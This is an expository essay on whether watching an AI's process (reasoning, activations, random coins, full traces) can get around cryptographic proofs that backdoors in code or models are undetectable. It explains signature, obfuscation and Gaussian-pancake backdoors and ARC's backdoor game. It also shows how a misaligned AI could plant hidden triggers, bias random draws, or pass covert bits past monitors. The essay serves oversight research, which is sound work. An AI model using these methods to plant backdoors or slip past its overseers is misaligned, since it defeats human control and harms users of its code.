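# Does watching an AI write code get around the cryptographic limits on auditing it?

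## What do the hardness results prove, and what does their auditor get to see?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in software that appears only on special inputs. In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund found one in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. It let anyone with a certain private key run commands remotely on an affected machine. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had secretly added it the month before.

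AI systems now write code too, and a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those of the people it works for) could write a program that passes every test and still contains a backdoor. The overseer is the person or system that judges whether the program is safe to use. The obvious method is to inspect the artifact, meaning the finished program or model without any record of how it was made. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors are infeasible to detect even for an auditor who reads every line of a program or every weight of a model (the weights are the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour).

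An overseer who runs the AI can often see more than the artifact it produces. The AI may write out its reasoning, and the overseer may control the hardware that holds the numbers inside its network and the random numbers it uses. Whether the theorems still apply to such an overseer depends on exactly what they prove, which takes a little cryptography to explain.

### Four ideas from cryptography

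A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying 1,931 by 3,571 takes a minute on paper and gives 6,895,601. Someone who has only the product can find the factors by trying one prime after another, but this becomes hopeless for numbers many hundreds of digits long. Anyone who knows 1,931, though, can find the other factor with a single division. A short secret like this, which makes an otherwise infeasible task easy, is called a key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and a task is infeasible if no efficient algorithm can do it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (a proof would settle the open question of whether P equals NP), so the theorems below all assume that a particular problem is hard.

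A program can recognise a valid digital signature without containing anything that helps its reader produce one. For example, a phone maker generates two keys, keeps the signing key secret and builds the verification key into every phone. The phone uses the verification key to check the signature attached to each update, and installs the update only if the check succeeds. Anyone can take the phone apart and read the verification key, but neither that key nor a large collection of genuine signed updates helps them sign an update of their own.

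Computational indistinguishability is the formal version of "looks the same". Take a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one, say 128 bits into 256. It has at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs among $2^{256}$ strings of that length, so almost no string is an output, and someone with unlimited time could try every seed and find out. If the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell its output from truly random bits noticeably better than by guessing. In symbols, two sources $P$ and $Q$ are indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm $A$ satisfies

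$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q}[A(Z)=1]\right|\le \text{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ sets the length of the secrets and $\text{negl}(n)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$.

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly tell from the code how it works. The version that matters most here is indistinguishability obfuscation, the main tool in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might compute $(a+b)^2$ and the other $a^2+2ab+b^2$, padded to equal length. A reader of the obfuscated code learns what the program computes but not which formula the programmer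 wrote.

### A backdoor as two algorithms and a key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that later work builds on. In its running example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back, but not on every possible application. The firm might want to sell customers a service that tells them which of the last digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank always approves the loan.

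The definition has two algorithms. Backdoor is a training procedure that returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key $bk$. Activate takes any ordinary input $x$ and the key and returns an input $x'$ close to $x$ on which the classifier gives the opposite answer, $\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$, with the two answers coded as $+1$ and $-1$. This part of the definition doesn't require the backdoor to be hidden. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a crude backdoor that satisfies it, in which the model checks whether the last bits of the input spell out a password and, if they do, gives the output the attacker wants. Anyone who reads the code finds both the backdoor and the password.

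A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell models produced by Backdoor from models produced by an honest training procedure, Train. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish versions of undetectability by the auditor's access. In the black-box version, the auditor may only run the model, on as many inputs as time allows, and look at the answers. In the white-box version, the auditor receives the complete description of the model, including every weight and connection, and may run any efficient algorithm on it.

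Both sides of the comparison are distributions of models because, for any single backdoored file, some algorithm has the right trigger written into it and detects that file at once. Kalavasis and colleagues use this to rule out a design in which the attacker hides in the model a logic puzzle that has a solution only if there is a backdoor. Such puzzles are hard to solve in general, but that doesn't make a particular one hard for every algorithm. For the backdoor to be undetectable in this sense, the attacker has to draw the secret at random from a source where a typical draw is hard.

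### A backdoor that testing cannot find

The signature-based construction of Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier $h$. The attacker generates a signing key and a verification key and treats each input as three parts: the bulk of the data $w$, one bit $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and a stretch of bits $\sigma$ where a signature could go. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

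The backdoor key is the signing key. To trigger the backdoor on a given input, the attacker picks $y$, signs, and writes the signature into its slot. This changes at most $n+1$ bits for an $n$-bit signature.

An auditor who can only run the model cannot tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ without forging a signature, because their answers differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Running a billion test cases does not help, even if they are cleverly chosen. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

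An auditor who reads the model has access to the verification key and the signature-checking routine, which are in the network alongside the original classifier. An honest loan model needs neither. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to work out that it has a backdoor. They sketch a variant whose signature check fits into a four-layer network and would look more natural, but they have no proof that an auditor reading the model would miss it. The XZ Utils backdoor also could be used only by the holder of a private key, and a developer still found it.

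A reader can spot the signature backdoor but can't produce an input that triggers it. An auditor who insists on seeing bad behaviour before rejecting a model will therefore accept this one, even with access to all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues first build a simpler version that uses a checksum instead of a signature. It fires when the parities of $n$ groups of input bits match a random pattern, which an ordinary input does with probability $2^{-n}$. That pattern is in the network, so a reader can both spot this backdoor and trigger it.

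### Backdoors that survive a full reading

Hiding the mechanism from someone who reads the code requires more, and Kalavasis and colleagues use obfuscation to do it. Their backdoored program runs a pseudorandom generator on some of the input bits, compares the output with a string stored in the code, and misbehaves if the two match. If the attacker generated the stored string from a seed, that seed is the key. If the string is truly random, almost certainly no seed produces it, so the check never succeeds and the program behaves exactly like a clean one. Obfuscation therefore makes the program with the random string indistinguishable from the clean program, since both compute the same thing. The generator makes the program with the random string indistinguishable from the one with a working key. So nobody can efficiently tell the clean program from the backdoored one, even with all the code.

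The honest model in this theorem is also obfuscated, which Kalavasis and colleagues justify by saying that firms want to protect their trade secrets. The theorem doesn't apply if the honest model is readable code, because a block of obfuscated code would stand out. The method is also far from practical, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

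Goldwasser and colleagues have a white-box construction that needs no obfuscation. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, but the construction covers only networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed matrix $A$ of random Gaussian numbers that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. A dishonest trainer draws the matrix together with a secret vector $z$ of plus and minus ones such that $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to any input then produces a quite different input with nearly the same output. In a small test with $n=100$ and $m=10$, $Az$ had a length of about $10^{-10}$ for the planted vector, while the smallest length that three search algorithms found without the secret was 0.03.

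Honest matrices of this shape also contain such vectors, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The two kinds of model are therefore statistically close, so even unlimited computing time would barely help an auditor. The difference between the two trainers lies almost entirely in the dishonest one's knowledge of $z$ rather than in the model.

This guarantee is weak unless the first layer compresses a great deal, because the gap between the two distributions is on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues on images of clothing uses $m=256$ and $n=784$, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. They leave the exact figure for concrete settings to future work. In the $n=100$ test, the planted vector is so good that the statistical guarantee no longer applies, though they think it plausible that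 no efficient test could tell the two distributions apart.

### The theorems are about a view

All these results have one logical form. Write $V$ for the view, everything that a given overseer gets to see. Then for every efficient algorithm $A$,

$$\left|\Pr[A(V_{\text{clean}})=1]-\Pr[A(V_{\text{backdoored}})=1]\right|\ \text{is small.}$$

For the signature backdoor, the statement is true when $V$ consists of answers to test queries and false when $V$ includes the network's structure, even though the model and key are the same in both cases.

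More generally, a hardness result for an overseer who sees certain information also holds for one who sees only part of it, since the first overseer could always ignore the rest. It may not hold for an overseer who sees more. The pseudorandom generator is again the simplest example. No efficient algorithm can tell its output from random bits, but an overseer who also has the seed can check where the output came from by running the generator once. So a proof that nobody can detect a backdoor from the artifact alone leaves open whether someone could detect it from the artifact and a record of how the AI wrote it.

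For an AI that writes code, the useful views are these, each adding to the one before:

1. The artifact alone. This is the white-box auditor of the theorems, who reads the whole program and knows nothing about its making.
2. The artifact and the AI's chain of thought, the text that a language model writes as working before or between its answers and actions.
3. All of that, and the AI's weights and activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input. They belong to the AI that wrote the program. If the artifact is itself a neural network, its own activations add nothing, because a white-box auditor can compute them.
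4. All of that, and the coins, meaning the random numbers the computation uses. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same model with the same request can write different programs. An overseer who has the weights, the inputs and the coins can rerun the computation and so has a trace, a complete step-by-step record of it.
5. The same record, but with supplied coins: random numbers that come from the overseer, or from a source the AI cannot influence.

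Supplying the trainer with random numbers changes who chooses them, but gives the overseer no more information than if the trainer had disclosed its own. Who chooses them matters because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their random-number backdoor stays hidden even after the trainer discloses the numbers.

A richer view also brings a practical difficulty that the formula leaves out. If the statement fails for some view, an efficient algorithm exists that tells clean from backdoored with a real advantage, but the overseer still has to find it. The algorithm is obvious in the generator example, though it may not be when the view includes billions of activations.

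### What the theorems leave open

Each construction above proves that an undetectable backdoor can exist. To use one, somebody has to run Backdoor, draw a random key, keep it, and later feed the program an input that only someone with the key could produce. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind a dishonest company, which could easily do all of this. The proofs don't address whether an AI system would or could do it. Goldwasser and colleagues also call their white-box construction a proof of concept, partly because training in practice usually adjusts the random starting weights, which might destroy the backdoor.

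An undetectable backdoor may still be possible to disarm. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the model's answers over random variations of the input, which weakens any trigger smaller than the variations. An attacker who knows the size of the variations can defeat this defence with a larger trigger. Further training can also fail. They show how to add one layer to any network so that it behaves the same but gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leaves it unchanged.

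Backdoors are not cryptographic by default either. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the most common kind in language model research, where the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of corrupted training examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and recovery success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret amounted to solving a standard hard problem from cryptography.

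The defender in this argument needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor facing a new model usually has none. The result is also about recovering the secret rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. But it does show that the cryptographic constructions get their strength from letting the attacker do more than poison labels. Kaneko lists other ways a secret rule can get into a model, including through the random numbers used in training and direct editing of the weights, and places the known cryptographic backdoors in this group. In the backdoor game of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, the attacker chooses the function. An AI that writes a program has similar freedom because it chooses the program's text directly, so the limits on poisoned labels do not protect its overseer.

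## Why would seeing the process change the answer?

Six years before Goldwasser and colleagues published their theorems, Paul Christiano described how an AI could get bad work past an overseer smarter than itself. Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), used the example of plagiarism in *The informed oversight problem* (2016). Suppose an overseer rewards an AI for original writing, and the AI copies a passage from one obscure source. To catch this from the text alone, the overseer has to compare it with everything the AI might have read, and being smarter than the AI does little to shorten that search. An overseer who can see what the AI read while writing needs only a handful of comparisons.

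Christiano also gave a toy model with an oracle $O$, a function that the AI can call but whose workings nobody can inspect. The finished output doesn't reveal which calls led to it. In the toy model this is easy to fix by giving the overseer a list of every query the AI made. A real neural network leaves a much messier record, and Christiano doubted that anyone could understand it.

### A string that may or may not be random

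In *Informed oversight*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) reduced the difficulty to one-way functions. An agent A outputs a string, and an overseer B decides how much to reward it. Let $O$ be a one-way function such as SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into 256 bits. In the "hash" version of the problem, B wants a string of the form $O(111x)$, the hash of something that starts with three ones. In the "random" version, A is supposed to pick its string uniformly at random, and B wants a string that is not $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. In both versions, B can't tell good strings from bad ones, even if B is smarter than A, so B has no good way to set the rewards. A's only advantage is that it knows how it made the string.

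The versions differ in what A could prove. In the hash version, A can reveal $x$ and B can check it with one computation. In the random version, an honest A has nothing to reveal. A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of Taylor's page, pointed out that only a bad string has a short proof in the random version. An A that cheated has that proof but no reason to reveal it. Backdoors resemble the random version because a key would prove that a program has a backdoor, but no secret would prove that a program has none.

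Taylor considers two solutions. In the first, B could see A's thoughts as well as its output, and would then have all the information that A used. She objects that B would have to understand something about A's mental architecture, and she would prefer a solution that assumes little about it. In the second, B could reward A for acting in a provably random way. That would solve the random version, but she doesn't expect it to work well for very different problems. Writing most of a program is one of those problems, because an AI can choose a constant at random but not the design of a login routine.

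### One constant with two possible histories

The random version carries over to code. Suppose a program has a recovery mode that opens when someone enters a 128-bit passcode whose SHA-256 hash equals a constant $c$ stored in the program. The overseer wants the recovery mode disabled, and the agreed method is to set $c$ to 256 random bits. There are $2^{128}$ possible passcodes and $2^{256}$ possible constants, so the chance that any passcode at all opens the recovery mode in an honestly written program is at most $2^{-128}$. A dishonest author instead picks a passcode $s$ at random and stores its hash as $c$. The author can then open the recovery mode, and in practice nobody else can.

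An overseer who has only the program sees 256 patternless bits in both cases. The direct test is to hash every possible code and compare each result with $c$. Since $2^{128}$ is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, a machine that tests $10^{18}$ codes a second would need $3.4\times10^{20}$ seconds, or about $10^{13}$ years, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. An overseer who saw $s$ while the author was working only has to hash $s$ and compare the result with $c$.

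The overseer may not know where in the record to look, but searching all of it takes little computing time if the values appear there in plain form. If the author's computation produced a billion intermediate values, an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes. More generally, the search takes roughly as long as the author's own work, because the author had to spend time producing each value. Taylor's objection applies here too, because an AI might represent $s$ internally in a form that the overseer doesn't recognise, and then hashing every value in the record would miss it.

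Clearing an honest author takes more evidence than catching a dishonest one. Finding $s$ anywhere in the record is enough to catch a dishonest author. But if the overseer has only part of the record and doesn't find $s$, the author might have computed $c$ in the missing part. An honest author's complete trace would show 256 draws from a random source going straight into the program. If the overseer can trust the draws, that trace is the proof of innocence that Taylor's honest agent lacked. The proof is long because it has to cover everything the author did.

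### Where the proofs stop

The general argument needs only a little notation. Write $a$ for an artifact and $t$ for the trace of the computation that produced it. By the theorems, no efficient algorithm can tell $a_{\text{clean}}$ from $a_{\text{backdoored}}$ noticeably better than by guessing. This is compatible with the existence of an efficient algorithm $D$ for which

$$\left|\Pr[D(a_{\text{clean}},t_{\text{clean}})=1]-\Pr[D(a_{\text{backdoored}},t_{\text{backdoored}})=1]\right|\approx 1.$$

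A two-bit example shows why. Suppose the artifact is a single bit chosen by a fair coin flip. An honest author leaves a trace equal to that bit, and a dishonest author leaves the opposite bit. In both cases the artifact and the trace are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so neither alone reveals whether the author is honest, but comparing them always does.

The proofs fail at a specific step when the auditor also sees a trace. They start by supposing that an auditor could tell, by reading the recovery program, whether $c$ is random or a hash. Someone trying to break the hash function could then build the program around a constant of unknown origin, and the auditor's verdict would reveal where the constant came from. Cryptographers believe that finding this out is infeasible, so they conclude that no efficient auditor of this kind exists. But if the auditor also demands a trace, the person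 trying to break the hash function can't supply the one a dishonest author would have, because it contains the secret $s$. Extending the proof to this case would require showing how to forge a convincing trace without $s$.

The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is an extreme case, because even unlimited computing time would barely help an auditor who has only the model. But the dishonest trainer has the planted vector $z$, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use it to prove ownership of a model. Anyone who receives $z$ can run the model on $z$ and on the all-zero input and see that the two outputs are nearly the same. Nobody can feasibly produce such a $z$ from the model alone. An overseer who found $z$ in a training trace could make the same check and detect the backdoor with two runs of the model.

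### ARC's game: is this input the trigger?

These examples involve particular backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem more generally, as a game between an attacker and a defender. Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a defender may be unable to tell whether a model has a backdoor at all, so the defender in this game has an easier task: deciding, when the model runs on a particular input, whether that input is the trigger.

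The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, and it may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a fresh random input, or $f^*$ and $x^*$. The defender also gets the full description of the function, and has to say which case it is.

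The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two functions that differ on one input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original. The order of the steps matters for a similar reason. Suppose each function answers 1 on exactly one input, like a lock with one combination. An attacker who knew $x^*$ before choosing $f$ could make $f$ the lock that $x^*$ opens and $f^*$ a lock with some other random combination. In step 4 the defender would see a lock and an input that doesn't open it, whether the lock was $f$ or $f^*$. The attacker would have made $f^*$ by removing a backdoor from $f$, but the game is meant to be about inserting one.

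If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

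$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $d$ is a million and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion, the chance of failure is on the order of one in a thousand. The defender wins by learning a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, using it to predict the answer on the given input, and repeating this several times. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender flags the input. A small sample seldom includes any of the rare inputs that the attacker changed, so the predictions tend to follow the original function.

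That strategy takes exponential time in general. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defender can win in the same way. Some classes also have a much faster defence that uses the steps by which the function computes its answer. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer, and a uniformly random input has only a $2^{-k}$ chance of reaching a particular answer $k$ checks deep.

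Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 possible answers and the backdoor changes the answer for at most one input in $2^{60}$. The original and backdoored trees give different answers for every input that follows the trigger's path in both. For these inputs to be rare enough, the two paths must have at least 60 questions in total, so at least one path has 30 or more. A random trigger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following a path that long in the original tree. So the long path is nearly always in the backdoored tree, and the defender only has to count the questions.

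This kind of defence doesn't always carry over. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, the trigger, even though every gate in it receives every pattern of signals at least one time in eight when the inputs are random. A defender looking for gates that receive unusual signals would therefore find none on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that rewriting the formula first might help.

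### The impossibility theorem and its key

Christiano and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.2) that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing when the program can be any Boolean circuit of polynomial size. Such circuits are networks of logic gates and can express essentially anything that neural networks can.

The attack uses a pseudorandom function, which assigns a bit to every input. Anyone with the key $K$ can compute these bits, but without $K$ they look like independent coin flips. The function is also "puncturable", meaning the attacker can use $K$ to make a restricted key $K'$ that gives the correct bit for every input except one of the attacker's choosing. To someone who has only $K'$, the missing bit still looks like a coin flip.

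The attacker picks $K$ at random, writes a circuit $C_K$ that computes the function, and obfuscates it to get $f$. After learning $x^*$, the attacker punctures the key there and obfuscates a second circuit:

$$f^*=\text{obfuscation of}\quad x\mapsto\begin{cases}C_{K'}(x) & \text{if } x\neq x^*,\\ 1-C_K(x^*) & \text{if } x=x^*.\end{cases}$$

The wrong bit at $x^*$ is a stored constant. The functions $f$ and $f^*$ differ only at $x^*$, which is one of $2^n$ inputs.

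To show that the defender can't tell $f$ from $f^*$, the proof introduces an intermediate circuit $\tilde f$. Like $f^*$, it uses the restricted key, but it stores the correct bit at $x^*$. So $\tilde f$ and $f$ give the same answer on every input, and obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. Before obfuscation, $\tilde f$ and $f^*$ differ only in the stored bit. Telling those two apart would require recognising the correct bit from only $K'$ and $x^*$, which puncturing prevents. Since $x^*$ is a random input, the pair $(f,x^*)$ has exactly the same distribution as $f$ with a fresh input. The defender therefore can't efficiently distinguish $f$ with an ordinary input from $f^*$ with its trigger, even though it is given the trigger and can read the whole circuit.

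With $K$, the defender wins every time. It runs both $C_K$ and the function it received on the input it received, then compares the outputs. If they match, the function is $f$. If they differ, the function is $f^*$ and the input is the trigger. Christiano and colleagues remark that the trigger would be easy to detect for a defender with the unpunctured key. The defender doesn't have to undo the obfuscation or understand the circuit, because it can use $K$ to compute the correct answer. A complete trace of this attacker's work would contain $K$, since the attacker generates it before building either circuit.

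### Giving the defender the attacker's trace

Christiano and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should study versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was produced. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanies the paper, suggests that the rules could require the defender to have access to the attacker's computational trace. ARC claims only that information about how a model was trained could "perhaps" make detection feasible, even under worst-case assumptions.

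ARC had a different attacker in mind from an AI that writes code. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) compares backdoors to deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. In this analogy, the deceptive AI corresponds to $f^*$, the training process is the attacker, and seeing the trace means observing training. The paper therefore recommends watching a model during training to see when the backdoor appears, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a released model whose every training step outsiders can replay and check. The game applies more literally when an AI writes code, because the AI is the attacker, the program is $f^*$, and the trace is a record of the AI's own computation.

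The proposal would have to be defined carefully, because the attacker in the existing game receives the trigger $x^*$ as an input, so a complete trace would include it. The defender could then trivially win against any attacker by checking whether its own input matches the trigger in the trace. ARC lists access to the trace among the constraints that could replace the random trigger. Replacing it would avoid this problem, because an attacker who chooses the trigger privately doesn't have to receive it in plain form.

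Christiano and colleagues' attacker stands for every choice of functions that the rules allow, rather than for an algorithm. This includes choices that nobody computed, which leave no trace. A version with traces would therefore need an attacker that actually runs, with rules about what information it may start with. If it could start with $K$ built into it in obfuscated form, its trace might be as hard to read as the circuit it produces. The remark about $K$ doesn't settle this case, because it applies to an attacker that generates the key in plain view.

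No published paper up to October 2026 appears to have formalised the trace variant. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) compares ARC's game with another framework, in which the distribution of inputs is fixed but the attacker may choose particular inputs. Each game is easier for the defender in one respect and harder in another, and the comparison doesn't involve a trace. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for better formal notions of defence against backdoors and cites ARC's paper, but it doesn't mention the variant either.

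The nearest formal result is Kaneko's, in which the defender recovers the secret trigger rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. The random numbers used in training don't prevent this, because the definition requires them to be independent of the secret. But this defender knows only the training procedure and never sees a record of the attacker's own run, where a key like $K$ or $s$ would appear.

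## Is it enough to see the random numbers, or must the overseer supply them?

An author who wants a key that nobody can guess has to pick it at random, so the random numbers, or coins, are an obvious part of the trace to check. An overseer could have the AI report them after it has finished, watch the AI draw them, or supply the numbers to the AI.

In the recovery program from the last section, the constant $c$ should be 256 random bits, but a dishonest author makes it the hash of a passcode they know. If the AI only reports $c$ as its random number, the overseer learns nothing new, because $c$ is already in the program. By watching the AI work, the overseer can see whether $c$ came straight from a random source or out of a hash function. The overseer could also supply $c$, and then wouldn't need to watch the AI draw it.

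### A matrix that only looks Gaussian

The clearest proof that reported coins are not enough comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, whose white-box backdoor tampers with nothing except the random numbers that training uses. The training method, Random Fourier Features, is an established way to build a classifier with one hidden layer. Given an input $x$, the classifier answers

$$h(x)=\text{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

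The classifier computes $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ by multiplying each number in $x$ by the matching number in $g_i$ and adding the products. An honest trainer draws every number in $g_1,\dots,g_m$ from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and every $b_i$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The $g_i$ are the rows of a random matrix. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$.

The dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data, but first picks a secret vector, the key $bk$. It then draws rows that look Gaussian but for which $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $bk$ to an input moves every cosine through a number of full turns plus half a turn. If $\langle g_1,bk\rangle=7.5$, for example, the first cosine makes seven and a half turns and ends at minus its old value. All $m$ cosines change sign this way, so their sum does too, and the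 classifier gives the opposite answer. This works with any method of choosing the weights, including methods meant to make classifiers resist small changes to the input.

An auditor who suspects this still has to find the direction of $bk$. Plotted along that direction, the rows bunch into evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Along almost any other direction, they form an ordinary bell curve. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell such samples from Gaussian ones, an assumption known as Continuous Learning With Errors. An algorithm that could do so would also find very short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on that problem being hard. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor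 for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, which is consistent with the assumption but can't prove it.

Using the backdoor can reveal its key, $bk$. The attacker adds the same $bk$ to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find $bk$ by subtracting the original from the changed version.

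### The numbers and where they came from

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor stays undetectable "even after revealing the randomness". The randomness here means only the matrix and the shifts $b_i$, which the trainer feeds into the algorithm. Both are already in the finished classifier, so disclosing them tells a white-box auditor nothing new. The trainer does not disclose how it drew the rows, a procedure that starts with picking $bk$.

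An overseer who saw the procedure could expose the backdoor by computing the fractional part of $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ for each row. In the backdoored matrix, nearly all of these values lie within 0.1 of one half. In an honestly generated matrix, they spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each has a 20% chance of falling in that range, and the chance that 100 rows all do is $0.2^{100}$, or about $10^{-70}$.

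A report of the coins can accurately list every number that training used and still leave out the key. Asking for the random bits behind the matrix isn't enough either if the trainer can invent bits that would produce it. Watching works better, but only if the overseer sees the numbers come from a trustworthy source and enter the algorithm unchanged. Watching a trainer load a finished matrix from a file is no better than reading a report.

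A client could also demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the backdoored classifier would pass, because the trainer did run it that way.

### Taking the draw away from the trainer

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies, each combining such a proof with some control over the random numbers. The client can supply the numbers as part of the input. The trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly. Or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together using a coin-flipping protocol.

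Having the client supply the coins works here because the algorithm is fixed. From data $D$ and coins $r$, the algorithm produces a classifier $T(D;r)$. This is the only correct classifier for that data and those coins, so the client can check whether the trainer delivered it, if necessary by rerunning the training. If the client drew $r$ at random, the correct classifier has exactly the distribution of honest training, because the trainer made no choices. A client who checks by rerunning doesn't need to assume that any problem is computationally hard.

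The same remedy works against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which the dishonest trainer can exploit because it knows the planted vector. If the client supplies the matrix, the trainer has to search for such a vector like everyone else, which is infeasible.

In a coin-flipping protocol, each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the commitments are in, the servers reveal their strings and combine them, making each final bit 1 if an odd number of the strings have a 1 in that place. One honest server is enough to make the result random, since the others had to fix their strings without knowing its string. A known weakness is that the last server to reveal its string learns the result first, and can pretend to have crashed if it dislikes the result. If the others then start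 again, the dishonest server gets a second draw.

### Choosing among fair draws

An AI that can discard a fair draw and ask for another has some control over the outcome, even if it never tampers with the source. If it wants the first $b$ bits of a number to match some pattern, each draw succeeds with probability $2^{-b}$, so it needs about $2^b$ draws. Choosing the best of $k$ draws therefore gives it control over about $\log_2 k$ bits. Sixteen draws give 4 bits, a million about 20, and a trillion about 40.

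A similar calculation bounds the harm. If a fair draw has some dangerous property with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ draws has it is at most $kp$. In the recovery program, a million tries raise the chance that some passcode fits $c$ from $2^{-128}$ to about $2^{-108}$, which is still negligible. But if one constant in 100,000 is weak in a way the AI can recognise, a million tries will almost certainly produce one.

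Small choices also add up if the AI can make them separately. An AI that redraws each bit until it gets the value it wants needs two draws per bit on average, so it can fix all 128 bits of a number with about 256 draws. Redrawing the whole number until it matched would take about $2^{128}$ draws. An overseer who supplies the random bits should therefore provide one batch and refuse requests for another. An overseer who watches the AI draw them needs a record of the draws it discarded as well as the ones it used.

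*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection also works in practice. Its sender passed on a private bit in all 8,192 test rounds by choosing among 16 ordinary replies from a small language model, while general-purpose monitors performed near chance.

### Coins that an honest author can show

In the examples so far, an honest author has nothing to hide, but some honest designs need a secret. Cryptographers draw this distinction for collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Someone must first generate the function's parameters from random numbers, called coins. A public-coin function stays secure even if attackers see all the coins, while a secret-coin function is secure only as long as attackers don't learn them.

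One secret-coin design hashes a number $x$ by raising a fixed number $g$ to the power $x$ and keeping the remainder after division by $N$, the product of two secret primes. For example, if $N=6{,}895{,}601$, the product of 1,931 and 3,571, anyone who knows the two primes can compute $1{,}930\times3{,}570=6{,}890{,}100$. Adding this number to $x$ never changes the hash, provided that $g$ and $N$ have no common factor. When $N$ is hundreds of digits long, someone who knows only $N$ can't feasibly find such a number. But the person who generated $N$ knows the primes and can therefore produce collisions, even after following the design exactly.

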